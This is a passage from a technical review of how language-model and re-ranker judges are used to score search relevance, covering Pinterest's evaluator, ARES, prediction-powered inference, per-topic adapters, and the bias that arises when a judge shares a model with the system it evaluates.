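| Germany | 0.470 | 0.020 | −0.021 to 0.078 |

Tau here measures agreement on which queries have better pages, so it doesn't show directly whether the evaluator would rank different versions of the search engine correctly. The results were weaker in France and Germany, probably because the training data was mostly in English.

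Tau can be low even when errors are small. For the most popular queries in France, tau was only 0.289, but the errors were about as small as for French queries overall. If most popular queries have similarly good pages, small errors are enough to change their order.

An A/B experiment relies on the difference between the two groups' scores for the same query. If the true scores are 0.80 for control and 0.81 for treatment, and the evaluator adds 0.02 to both, the measured difference is still 0.01. Wang and colleagues found that errors in these paired differences were even closer to zero than errors in single scores.

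*Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer evaluator based on Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes images as input. In the US, its scores were 0.021 too high on average, but the mean error in paired differences was 0.000, and the middle 80% of those errors ranged from −0.013 to 0.013. In France, Germany and Brazil, the mean error in paired differences was also close to zero, but the range was three to five times as wide. The errors probably cancel partly because some Pins appear in both groups, and the evaluator makes the same mistake about them in each.

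On the same new test data, the Qwen model matched the human grade for 82.9% of pairs, with a tau of 0.534, and XLM-RoBERTa matched it for 80.8%, with a tau of 0.490. Both models had more exact matches than the 2025 evaluator but a lower tau. The two years' results aren't directly comparable because the training and test data had changed.

### Detecting smaller changes

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest change that an experiment can reliably detect. With human labels, Pinterest's MDE was usually 1.3% to 1.5% of the average page score. With the evaluator, it fell to 0.25% or less. Pinterest's researchers use the formula

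MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ² / *n*) / μ,

where *n* is the number of queries, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and μ is their average. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

Cheap labels allow a larger *n*, but most of the improvement came from stratified sampling, which lowers σ. Pinterest divides its queries into groups (strata) by topic and popularity, then samples a planned number from each. This removes the variation caused by happening to draw too many queries from a topic with unusually good or bad results.

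In an invented example, half of all queries are about fashion, with an average score of 0.9, and half are about art, with an average of 0.7. The standard deviation within each topic is 0.05. The total variance is 0.05² within topics plus 0.1² between them, which gives a σ of 0.11. Stratified sampling by topic removes the variance between topics and leaves a σ of 0.05.

| Sampling | Queries | σ | Reduction in σ |
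|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2,000 | 0.184 | |
| Stratified | 2,000 | 0.096 | 48% |
| Stratified | 5,000 | 0.061 | 67% |

The reductions in this table are calculated from the σ values. Wang and colleagues report a 52% reduction for the second row, but 52% is the share of σ that remains.

According to the formula, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 queries would alone lower the MDE by 37%, and the fall in σ would alone lower it by 67%. Together they would make it 4.8 times smaller, which is close to the reported improvement. But even with a perfect average score of 1, the last row gives an MDE of 0.34%, so Pinterest's figure of 0.25% must also depend on something else. One reason may be that Pinterest compares the same queries in both groups, which the formula doesn't account for.

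The evaluator mattered mainly because it made this design affordable. Judging 25 results for 5,000 queries in each of two groups takes up to 250,000 labels. At Pinterest's prices, that many labels would cost $25,000 from human annotators and about $5 from the 2026 evaluator.

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) only accounts for random variation between samples. If the evaluator favours the new version's results for reasons other than relevance, a larger sample will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

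This risk is greatest when Pinterest tests changes to its relevance ranking model. Wang and colleagues say the company still uses human labels for those experiments "to avoid potential bias". They don't describe the bias, but the 2024 paper suggests a cause. Pinterest trained its live ranking model on 30 million labels from a fine-tuned language model of the same kind as the evaluator. If the two models overrate the same Pins, a ranker that shows more of those Pins will appear to have improved. A later section covers this problem for search re-rankers.

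### How ARES trains its judges

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, use a small human-labelled sample to correct the evaluator's average. ARES evaluates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. It has one judge for each of three questions:

- **Context relevance:** does the retrieved passage help to answer the question?
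- **Answer faithfulness:** does the passage support the answer?
- **Answer relevance:** does the answer address the question?

Pinterest started with millions of human labels, but ARES generates its own training data. It prompts Flan-T5 XXL, a general model with 11 billion parameters, with a few examples to write questions and answers based on passages from the collection that the system searches. ARES keeps a question only if searching for it returns the original passage as the top result.

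Half of the irrelevant examples in ARES use randomly chosen passages or answers. The other half are harder. For context relevance, they use another passage from the same document or a passage with similar wording. For the two answer judges, Flan-T5 writes an answer that contradicts the correct one. The researchers then fine-tune a separate copy of DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has about 300 million parameters, for each judge.

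ARES tested its context and answer relevance judges on nine artificial systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. The table averages 12 tests, two on each of six datasets. RAGAS is a set of ready-made prompts for a general-purpose judge, here GPT-3.5.

| Method | Human labels | Kendall's tau | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 300 | 0.92 | 86% |
| ARES judges without correction | | 0.88 | 86% |
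| GPT-3.5 with examples and correction | 300 | 0.86 | 74% |
| RAGAS | None | 0.83 | 48% |
| Human labels only | 1,350 | 0.83 | |

With nine systems, a tau of 0.92 means one or two pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.83 means three are. The fine-tuned judges were clearly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on single items, but this made only a small difference to the ranking.

Artificial systems may be easier to rank than real ones, because their failures are created by randomly substituting passages and answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested ten real systems on three of the datasets, where tau ranged from 0.82 to 1. For faithfulness, they used ARES to estimate the share of supported answers in two human-labelled datasets. The estimates were 47.8% and 83.5%, compared with 45.8% and 85.9% based on the human labels.

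### Correcting a biased evaluator

The correction comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It requires a large set of *N* items that only the evaluator has labelled and a small set of *n* items with both kinds of label. With *f* for the evaluator's label and *Y* for the human label,

corrected average = (average of *f* over the *N* items) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* items).

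The second term estimates how much the evaluator overrates items on average. In a hypothetical example, the evaluator labels 70% of 10,000 retrieved passages as relevant. People also label a separate random sample of 300 passages.

| | Human: relevant | Human: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: relevant | 174 | 42 | 216 |
| Evaluator: irrelevant | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

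In the sample, the evaluator labels 72% of passages relevant and human raters label 60% relevant, so the evaluator's figure is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²<sub>f−Y</sub> / *n* + σ²<sub>f</sub> / *N*),

where σ²<sub>f−Y</sub> is the variance of the evaluator's errors and σ²<sub>f</sub> is the variance of its labels. Here this is 4.4 points, compared with 5.5 points for the 300 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the evaluator would take about 475 human labels. The saving is useful but modest, because the first term dominates and labelling more items with the evaluator does almost nothing to reduce it.

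The same approach works with general-purpose judges. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human-labelled product searches with Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 more. This lowered the standard error of the share of relevant results among the top four from 4.45 to 3.50. With only 3,000 searches judged by Claude, the standard error was nearly as low.

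### When the correction fails

The correction helps only if the evaluator is reasonably accurate. If the evaluator in the example disagreed with the human raters on 40% of passages, with equal numbers of errors in each direction, the interval would grow to 7.2 points, wider than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the evaluator's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 gives the human average alone, and a weight of 1 gives the original corrected average.

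A very small human sample gives an unreliable estimate of the bias. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that ARES could not meaningfully separate the artificial systems with fewer than about 100 to 150 labels. On context relevance for Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, tau was 0.44 with 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 0.89 with 300. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels in its software for reporting any result, but telling similar systems apart usually takes many more.

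The human-labelled sample must also come from the same population as the other items. At Pinterest, the 2025 evaluator overrated pages by 0.005 in the US and 0.021 in France. A correction based on American labels would leave about three-quarters of the French error uncorrected. Divekar warns that old labels can cause the same problem if users' queries have since changed.

The labels used for the correction should not also be used to train the evaluator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this reuse "double-dipping". An evaluator makes fewer errors on items it has seen in training, so the estimated bias is too small and the confidence interval too narrow. ARES has a mild form of this problem because it uses the same human labels to decide when to stop training and to calculate the correction.

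If the labels come from a model instead of humans, the correction moves the estimate towards that model's judgments, which defeats much of the purpose. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced their human labels with 500 from GPT-4, tau fell by 0.05 to 0.17 in five of six tests.

ARES uses one set of 300 labels for all nine artificial systems. If it applies the formula above as written, it subtracts the same amount from every system's score, which leaves their order unchanged. The reported rise in tau from 0.88 to 0.92 is therefore hard to attribute to the correction itself.

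This may also explain why ARES ranked systems well on a fact-checking dataset, with a tau of 0.89, even though its answer-relevance judge, trained on Natural Questions, was only 28.4% accurate there. Between 70% and 90% of the answers in these tests were relevant, so a judge that rejected nearly all of them would have very low accuracy. Better systems would still get higher scores if the few answers it accepted were mostly relevant. ARES ranked systems poorly when the material differed more from the training data. With judges trained on the same English questions, tau was only 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

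Applying the same correction to every system can distort comparisons if the evaluator's error differs between them. Suppose the search engine in the example has a rival whose true rate is also 58%, but the evaluator overestimates the rival's rate by only 4 points, giving 62%. Subtracting the first engine's 12 points would put the rival at 50%, so two equally good engines would appear to be 8 points apart.

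In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found an error of this kind in real data. Fiedler had general-purpose judges mark two models' answers to exam questions, then estimated the judges' error rates from one model's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. On biology questions, this led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. One judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler recommends checking this figure for each system before applying the same correction to all of them, which requires some human labels for every system.

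## One relevance classifier for each search topic and its human assessor

The evaluators at Pinterest and in ARES apply one standard of relevance to every query. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, instead train a separate evaluator for each query. Each evaluator learns from the labels of the person who judged that query's results, and is used only to label more results for the same query. The researchers aim to keep old test collections usable for new search systems.

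### Pools and the documents outside them

A test collection contains documents, queries (called topics) and human relevance judgments. Nobody can judge every document for every topic, so TREC's organisers use pooling. They merge the top results of many search systems into a pool for each topic, and an assessor judges everything in it. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) explain in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that any document outside the pool then counts as not relevant.

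This can put new systems at a disadvantage. Suppose an old system returns six relevant documents in its top ten, all of them judged. A new system returns seven, but two of them were never in the pool, so it gets credit for only five and ranks below the old system.

The size of the problem depends on the pool. For the TREC-8 collection of 1999, assessors judged the top 100 results from 71 system outputs, or 86,830 documents for 50 topics. Voorhees and colleagues later had assessors judge 3,842 more documents from five new outputs (three of them from neural models) and 52 old outputs left out of the original pools. Only 158 of these, or 4%, were relevant. Adding the new judgments barely changed the ranking of all 134 outputs (tau above 0.99), although on one topic a neural system rose 53 places.

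TREC-8 was unusually expensive, and newer collections have shallower pools. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes one with 8.8 million short passages. In 2020, assessors judged the top ten results of every system, then more passages that a classifier had picked as likely to be relevant. This gave 11,386 judgments for 54 topics. When the organisers simulated the absence of each team in turn, most systems kept their rank or moved only slightly. This suggests that the collection can fairly rank other systems from the same period, but it is weaker evidence for much later ones.

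The classifier in that procedure learns from the judgments on one topic and suggests what the assessor should read next. Gienapp and colleagues go further and accept the classifier's label as a relevance judgment.

### An adapter for each topic

Their method starts with the re-ranker monoT5, which has 222 million parameters. For each topic, they train an independent LoRA adapter with 26 million weights on that topic's human judgments, reduced to "relevant" and "not relevant". A collection with 54 topics needs one copy of monoT5 and 54 adapters, which researchers can download and run on an ordinary graphics card.

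The adapter is meant to overfit, which developers normally try to prevent. It should learn the peculiarities of its training examples instead of a general rule. If someone asks whether goldfish grow, one assessor might accept a passage about carp in general and another might reject it. A general evaluator has to average their judgments, while the adapter should copy the assessor who judged this topic. That assessor may no longer be available. When Voorhees and colleagues extended TREC-8 after two decades, they had to use different assessors and show them the old judgments as a guide.

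In 2007, Büttcher and colleagues introduced the idea of using a classifier for each topic to fill gaps in relevance judgments, and trained theirs on word frequencies. According to Gienapp and colleagues, this approach worked poorly on deep pools. The new classifiers start from monoT5, so they can estimate relevance in general before they are trained on any of the assessor's judgments.

### Why the loss needs weights

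Relevant documents are rare, so a model can do well in training by rejecting everything. To prevent this, Gienapp and colleagues use a weighted squared error. For a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a human label *y* of 0 or 1, the loss for one document is

*w* × (*y* − *s*)²,

where *w* is 0.95 if the document is relevant and 0.05 if it isn't.

In a set of 100 documents, for example, five might be relevant. Without weights, a model that scores every document 0 has a total loss of 5, while one that scores every document 1 has a loss of 95. With weights, both have a loss of 4.75, and a model can reduce its loss much further only by distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

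These weights give relevant and non-relevant documents equal total weight when 5% of the documents are relevant. In the first experiment below, 12% were relevant, so the relevant documents together carried about 2.6 times as much weight as the rest. With no information about a document, the model's best score for it would be 0.72. A model trained this way finds nearly all relevant documents but also accepts too many others. Gienapp and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights to each collection.

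### Deep and shallow pools

The first experiment tested whether the method works when judgments are plentiful. It used 47 topics from Robust04, a collection of news and government documents, with an average of 183 relevant and 1,350 irrelevant documents per topic. The researchers compared monoT5 with a small bi-encoder and a small cross-encoder, training on 80% of each topic's judgments and testing on the rest. When all weights were trained, all three models reached an average F1 above 0.88, with almost perfect recall and lower precision, and monoT5 did best. Training only LoRA adapters lowered precision by 0.05 to 0.1.

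The second experiment used only 64, 128, 192 or 256 judgments per topic, about one in eight of them relevant. It added 57 topics from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, all with more than 50 relevant passages. Precision was nearly perfect on these topics but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on Robust04. Gienapp and colleagues point out that monoT5's original training data comes from the same source as the Deep Learning passages. More judgments helped, but the gains were small beyond 128.

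They then simulated incomplete pools. They kept the human labels for the top 100 results of a few randomly chosen systems, used the adapters to label everything else, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking based on all the human labels. With only three or four systems in the pool, Spearman's rho was about 0.95 if the adapters had enough training data. With a fifth of the systems, it exceeded 0.99.

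Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant gave worse and less stable rankings in the smallest pools, but the difference mostly disappeared as the pools grew. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) lists 59 system outputs for the passage task, so a fifth of them is about 12. The adapters therefore matter most for collections built from only a few systems.

### Adapters against prompted judges

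The third experiment compared the adapters with prompted general-purpose judges on the 2020 collection. In the revised version of the paper, which tests five prompted models, the adapters agreed with the human labels at an alpha of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for the prompted judges. When the researchers ranked systems by nDCG over the top 50 results, the adapters' rankings correlated with the human ranking at a rho of 0.96 to 0.97, while the prompted judges reached at most 0.87. Over the top ten results, the adapters' advantage was smaller and often not statistically significant. Models that reason before answering did no better than simpler ones.

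The first version of the paper shows how the results depend on the number of human labels. Its prompted judge is GPT-4o with UMBRELA, a widely used prompt for relevance judgments.

| Method | Human examples per topic | Rho, nDCG@10 | Rho, nDCG@50 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 64 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Adapter | 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Adapter | 192 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Adapter | 256 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
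| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Unjudged counted as irrelevant | | −0.28 | 0.52 | −0.48 |

GPT-4o was given at most eight examples, while each adapter was trained on at least 64. With eight examples, GPT-4o still matched the three adapters with the smallest training sets on nDCG@50, and only the adapter trained on 256 examples was clearly ahead. The revised version of the paper reports much higher agreement for the adapters, at 0.81 or more instead of 0.49 to 0.69, so the size of their lead depends heavily on the details of the test.

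### How much was left to predict

Gienapp and colleagues say that they sampled 256 passages per topic from all the topics, but the collection has 11,386 judgments for 54 topics, an average of 211 per topic. Some topics have larger pools, but they don't explain what they did for topics with fewer than 256 passages. In an average topic, training on 64 passages leaves about 147 to predict, training on 128 leaves 83, training on 192 leaves 19, and training on 256 leaves none.

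It is also unclear which passages count towards alpha. The paper refers to the complete label set, which would include passages the adapters had already seen in training. However, the result for the baseline that counts unjudged passages as irrelevant suggests otherwise. If a judge rejects everything and a share *p* of the passages is relevant, alpha works out as

−*p* / (2 − *p*).

The baseline's alpha in the revised version is −0.335, which requires half of the passages to be relevant. Relevant passages are much rarer in the pools as a whole. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) puts them at 19% across past Deep Learning collections, which would give the baseline an alpha of about −0.10. If the baseline had kept the human labels for the training passages, its alpha should have been well above zero.

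The sampling may explain this. Suppose a topic has 300 judged passages, 60 of them relevant. A training sample of 256 passages, one in eight of them relevant, uses 32 relevant and 224 irrelevant passages. That leaves 28 relevant and 16 irrelevant passages for the test set, which is therefore 64% relevant.

If this is what happened, the adapters' alpha isn't inflated by passages they had seen, but it comes from a small and unusual set. Real unjudged documents are mostly irrelevant, as the 4% in the TREC-8 study shows. Consider an adapter that accepts 90% of relevant passages and 5% of irrelevant ones:

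| Relevant passages in the test | Precision | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.85 |
| 4% | 43% | 0.55 |

The same adapter would get excellent results in the paper's test but mediocre ones on the documents it is meant for. The mix of passages may also partly explain the near-perfect precision on the Deep Learning topics in the second experiment. But if all the judges labelled the same passages, the mix doesn't explain the lead over prompted judges. A judge that labels too many passages relevant would do even worse where relevant passages are rare.

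The rank correlations are also hard to explain. According to the paper, the sampled passages kept their human labels. With up to 256 human labels per topic, the baseline would have had nearly all the judgments and should have ranked the systems almost correctly. But its rho on nDCG@10 was −0.28 in the first version, so it tended to rank better systems lower. The paper doesn't explain this, and it is unclear whether the prompted judges' rankings also used the human labels. The simulation with incomplete pools is better evidence because it is clear which labels came from people.

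### Prompted judges that accept too much

Gienapp and colleagues found that the prompted judges labelled too many passages as relevant. The judges did this to a similar degree for every system, so they still ranked the systems fairly well despite their low alpha.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in four small open models on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. The table shows the models' yes-or-no judgments for 2020. The "overrated" and "underrated" columns give shares of all passages. The next two columns are calculated from these shares and the kappa values, which together imply that about 15% of the passages were relevant.

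| Model | Overrated | Underrated | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.8% | 1.7% | 52% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 23.4% | 2.8% | 27% | 19% | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3% | 4.4% | 26% | 30% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.6% | 6.2% | 22% | 43% | 0.27 |

All four overrated many more passages than they underrated, partly because there were so many irrelevant passages to overrate. Llama rejected 43% of the relevant passages and accepted only 22% of the irrelevant ones, so it wasn't lenient in the ordinary sense. It still labelled 27% of all passages relevant, compared with 15% for the assessors. Gemma was lenient, since it accepted more than half of the irrelevant passages.

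On the four-grade scale, the models rated 45% to 67% of the 2020 passages too high. Most of these errors were moderate, and irrelevant passages rarely received the top grade. The models' confidence did not help identify the mistakes. Gemma's average confidence was 0.983 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.979 when it wrongly accepted one.

The wording of a passage also affected its grade. Yu and colleagues had another model shorten or lengthen passages and check that the meaning stayed the same. Shorter versions tended to get lower grades, and longer versions of poorly rated passages tended to get higher ones. An adapter might have a similar weakness, since it also judges from the text alone.

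The models did better when they compared two passages that the assessors had graded differently. Yu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the models gave inconsistent answers for 24% to 45% of pairs. When they chose the same passage in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

Larger models can err in the opposite direction. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles from two older test collections. The table gives the range across the two collections. Search systems had ranked the irrelevant articles highly.

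| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90–94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 20–22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 17–19% |

The two GPT models missed more than a quarter of the relevant articles. One reason may be that an article counted as relevant if the assessor had highlighted any part of it, however short. In a separate test, the models had difficulty finding short relevant passages in long articles.

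Whether a prompted judge is too generous thus depends on the model, the documents and the assessors' definition of relevance. Human labels can show whether a judge is too generous or too strict, and researchers could use them to adjust its threshold for each topic. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that relevance judgment depends more on calibration than on reasoning. Their adapters learn the cutoff for relevance from dozens of judgments, so it would be fairer to compare them with a prompted judge calibrated on the same judgments than with one given eight examples.

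### Rules for using the adapters

Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 human judgments per topic. A new topic without any judgments still needs a prompted judge or a human assessor. They also set limits on what researchers may do with a trained adapter:

- **No transfer between topics.** An adapter for one topic can't judge another, even a similar one, because it has learned where one assessor drew the line on one question.
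- **No use inside a search system.** A system that used an adapter to rank or filter results would have access to the test's answers.
- **No training on its labels.** A search model trained on an adapter's output would learn to please the evaluator instead of finding relevant documents.
- **No mixing of old and new scores.** If a new system's score uses the adapter's labels, researchers must rescore the older systems with the same labels before comparing them.

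Anyone who builds adapters for another collection should also check that the base model wasn't trained on that collection's test judgments.

The researchers argue that these rules avoid circularity, where the same model both ranks the results and judges them, because an adapter is useless as a general ranker. But the adapters start from monoT5, so search systems that are also built on it could share some of the adapters' mistakes.

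## Search re-rankers used as relevance judges

Re-rankers already estimate how relevant a document is to a query, so researchers can use them as relevance judges with little or no further training. This becomes a problem when the search system being evaluated contains the same model or a closely related one.

### How re-rankers score a passage

Many search engines work in two stages. A fast method such as BM25, which matches words in the query to words in each document, picks perhaps 1,000 candidates from millions. A re-ranker, which would be too slow to run on the whole collection, then processes the query together with each candidate, scores each pair, and sorts the candidates by score.

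The three re-ranker families in this section were all trained on MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries with passages that people marked as relevant.

monoT5 comes from Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*. They fine-tuned Google's T5 to read a query and a document and answer "true" or "false". As with UniEval's "yes" and "no", the score is the probability of "true" as a share of the two words' combined probability.

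RankLLaMA, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval*, built from Llama 2, has a final layer that turns the model's representation of the text into a single number. In training, it scores one relevant passage and 15 others that the first search stage ranked highly. The loss is

−log { exp(*s*<sub>+</sub>) / [exp(*s*<sub>+</sub>) + Σ exp(*s*<sub>−</sub>)] },

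where *s*<sub>+</sub> is the score of the relevant passage and the sum covers the other 15. Adding 5 to all 16 scores leaves the loss unchanged. The model therefore learns which passages are better than others, but training doesn't fix a score above which a passage counts as relevant.

Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it answers "true" or "false", and its score is again the probability of "true". Weller, Ricci and colleagues (*Rank1*, 2025) trained it on about 386,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1, a large general model. In one example, the query is whether snow leopards change colour, and the passage says that their fur varies from smoky grey to yellowish tan. The reasoning covers two possible meanings of "varies", change in one animal over time and differences between animals, and ends with "false".

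### Ranking and judging as one prediction

Soboroff (2024), who works at the US standards institute that runs TREC, writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A ranker and a judge both take a query and a document and predict whether the document is relevant. If a model's predictions serve as the answer key, a ranking gets the highest possible score by placing the documents the model judged relevant above all others. A ranker that is better than the model has to disagree with it somewhere, and each disagreement counts as a mistake.

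Suppose passages A and B answer a query, and C and D don't. A model scores A at 0.9, C at 0.8, B at 0.4 and D at 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 it labels A and C relevant. One search system uses this model as its re-ranker, and a rival system puts A and B first. The table gives their average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each relevant passage's position.

| System | Order | Score with correct labels | Score with the model's labels |
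|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the judge | A, C, B, D | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Rival | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The model's labels reverse the result. This happens however good or bad the model is, because sorting by a score always puts the passages above the threshold ahead of those below it. An automatic judge's labels therefore can't show that another ranker is better than the judge itself.

Human labels also impose a ceiling, as Soboroff accepts. On the 2019 Deep Learning collection, Rank1-7B had an nDCG@10 of 66.1, compared with 77.2 for RankLLaMA-13B. But 16% of Rank1-7B's top-ten results had not been judged, and so counted as irrelevant. Weller and colleagues labelled the unjudged passages and rechecked those that counted as errors, after which Rank1-7B scored 78.6 and RankLLaMA-13B 76.9. Because Weller and colleagues developed Rank1, labels from an independent team would be stronger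 evidence.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, also see no fundamental difference between an automatic judge and a re-ranker. They give human labels a special status because search engines exist to serve people, and only people can say whether a result was useful to them.

### Evidence from UMBRELA and TREC

Supporters of automatic judges reply that the rankings of real systems hardly change. Their main evidence comes from *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), an open version of a method used at Bing. It prompts GPT-4o to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is, then to choose one of four relevance grades. On the Deep Learning collections from 2019 to 2023, kappa with the human assessors was 0.42 to 0.50 for yes-or-no labels, and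 Kendall's tau for the ranking of systems was 0.87 to 0.94.

TREC's organisers then tried UMBRELA in a live evaluation in 2024, with new queries to reduce the chance that GPT-4o had seen the answers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's labels with human ones on 27 queries and 77 system outputs. Tau between the resulting system rankings was 0.89 for nDCG@20 and 0.94 for nDCG@100. On single queries, tau for nDCG@20 averaged only 0.55, so many of the errors cancelled out across queries. Having human assessors correct UMBRELA's labels did not clearly improve the rankings. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic labels can replace human ones for comparing systems.

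The choice of measure affects this result. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal documents, found model-generated labels usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10 but inadequate for precision or recall over the top ten results. The study advises testing a judge on the comparison it will be used for.

Clarke and Dietz dispute the conclusion because researchers mostly need to compare the best systems. Among the top 15 systems in the 2024 evaluation, tau fell to 0.56, so UMBRELA reversed about a fifth of the pairs of them. With only 27 queries, some of those reversals may be noise.

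Their team had also entered a system built to exploit automatic judging. It collected the top results of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted the resulting ranking. The system placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA as its final re-ranker. Scores based on human labels went up, so UMBRELA is a good re-ranker, but it was no longer a good judge. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

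One possible defence is that a judge can be too expensive to use as a ranker, or can have information that the ranker lacks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises both points, but notes that cost is no barrier when a system re-ranks only a few documents.

The bias can also favour systems built on a different model from the judge. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) sorted the BM25 results for the 2019 queries by their human labels, which gives the best possible order. With human labels, this order scored 0.892 and RankT5, a re-ranker based on T5, scored 0.731. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same order scored 0.864 and RankT5 scored 0.916. Part of the reversal is unsurprising, because the order based on human labels loses points wherever Gemini disagrees with them. But RankT5 gained from many of the same disagreements,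 which suggests that the two models differ from the human assessors in similar ways. Balog and colleagues found no sign that Gemini preferred passages rewritten by another Gemini model.

### Eight re-rankers as judges

Meng and colleagues tested the three families directly, with eight re-rankers ranging from 220 million to 32 billion parameters. They used the five Deep Learning collections from 2019 to 2023 and turned the re-rankers' outputs into yes-or-no labels in two ways:

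- **Direct generation** takes the word "true" or "false" as the label. It works for monoT5 and Rank1 but not for RankLLaMA, which produces only a number.
- **Score thresholding** works for all eight, using a threshold taken from another year's collection.

The table compares selected judges with UMBRELA. The tau values are for rankings by mean average precision (MAP) over the top 100 results. RankLLaMA uses a threshold, and the other re-rankers use direct generation.

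| Judge | Kappa, 2019 | Kappa, 2022 | Kappa, 2023 | Tau, 2019 | Tau, 2022 | Tau, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 0.499 | 0.421 | 0.418 | 0.946 | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| monoT5 base (220M) | 0.389 | 0.239 | 0.269 | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.792 |
| monoT5 3B | 0.386 | 0.279 | 0.335 | 0.895 | 0.879 | 0.829 |
| RankLLaMA-13B | 0.407 | 0.260 | 0.314 | 0.892 | 0.841 | 0.785 |
| Rank1-7B | 0.429 | 0.425 | 0.382 | 0.901 | 0.922 | 0.889 |
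| Rank1-14B | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.394 | 0.892 | 0.937 | 0.909 |
| Rank1-32B | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.899 |

Rank1 came close to UMBRELA in agreement with the assessors in 2022, and it ranked systems better than UMBRELA in both 2022 and 2023. monoT5 and RankLLaMA agreed much less with the assessors in those years. The collections from 2021 onwards use a newer and much larger set of passages than the one the re-rankers were trained on, and Rank1 performed better than the other two after this change. Larger Rank1 models were not consistently better judges. The 7B version had a higher kappa than both larger versions in three of the five years.

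Meng and colleagues report that re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases. They seem to count a case as a success if any one of the re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA. With direct generation, the best re-ranker reached UMBRELA's kappa in two of the five years, but only three of the 30 individual kappa values were that high. For tau, 11 of 60 values reached UMBRELA's. A single re-ranker chosen in advance is therefore likely to fall short of UMBRELA more often than the reported 40% to 50% suggests.

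Thresholds did not always carry over between years. For rankings based on the position of the first relevant result, the best threshold for RankLLaMA-13B was around 5 in 2022 and around 0 in 2023. This fits the model's training loss, which ignores the absolute level of the scores. Rank1's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few labels.

### Nine systems under each judge

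To measure bias, Meng and colleagues had the judges evaluate search systems that contained the same re-rankers:

1. BM25 retrieved the top 1,000 passages for each query.
2. Each of the eight re-rankers sorted those passages. With BM25's original order, this gave nine systems.
3. Each judge labelled passages as relevant or irrelevant, and the researchers calculated every system's MAP from that judge's labels.
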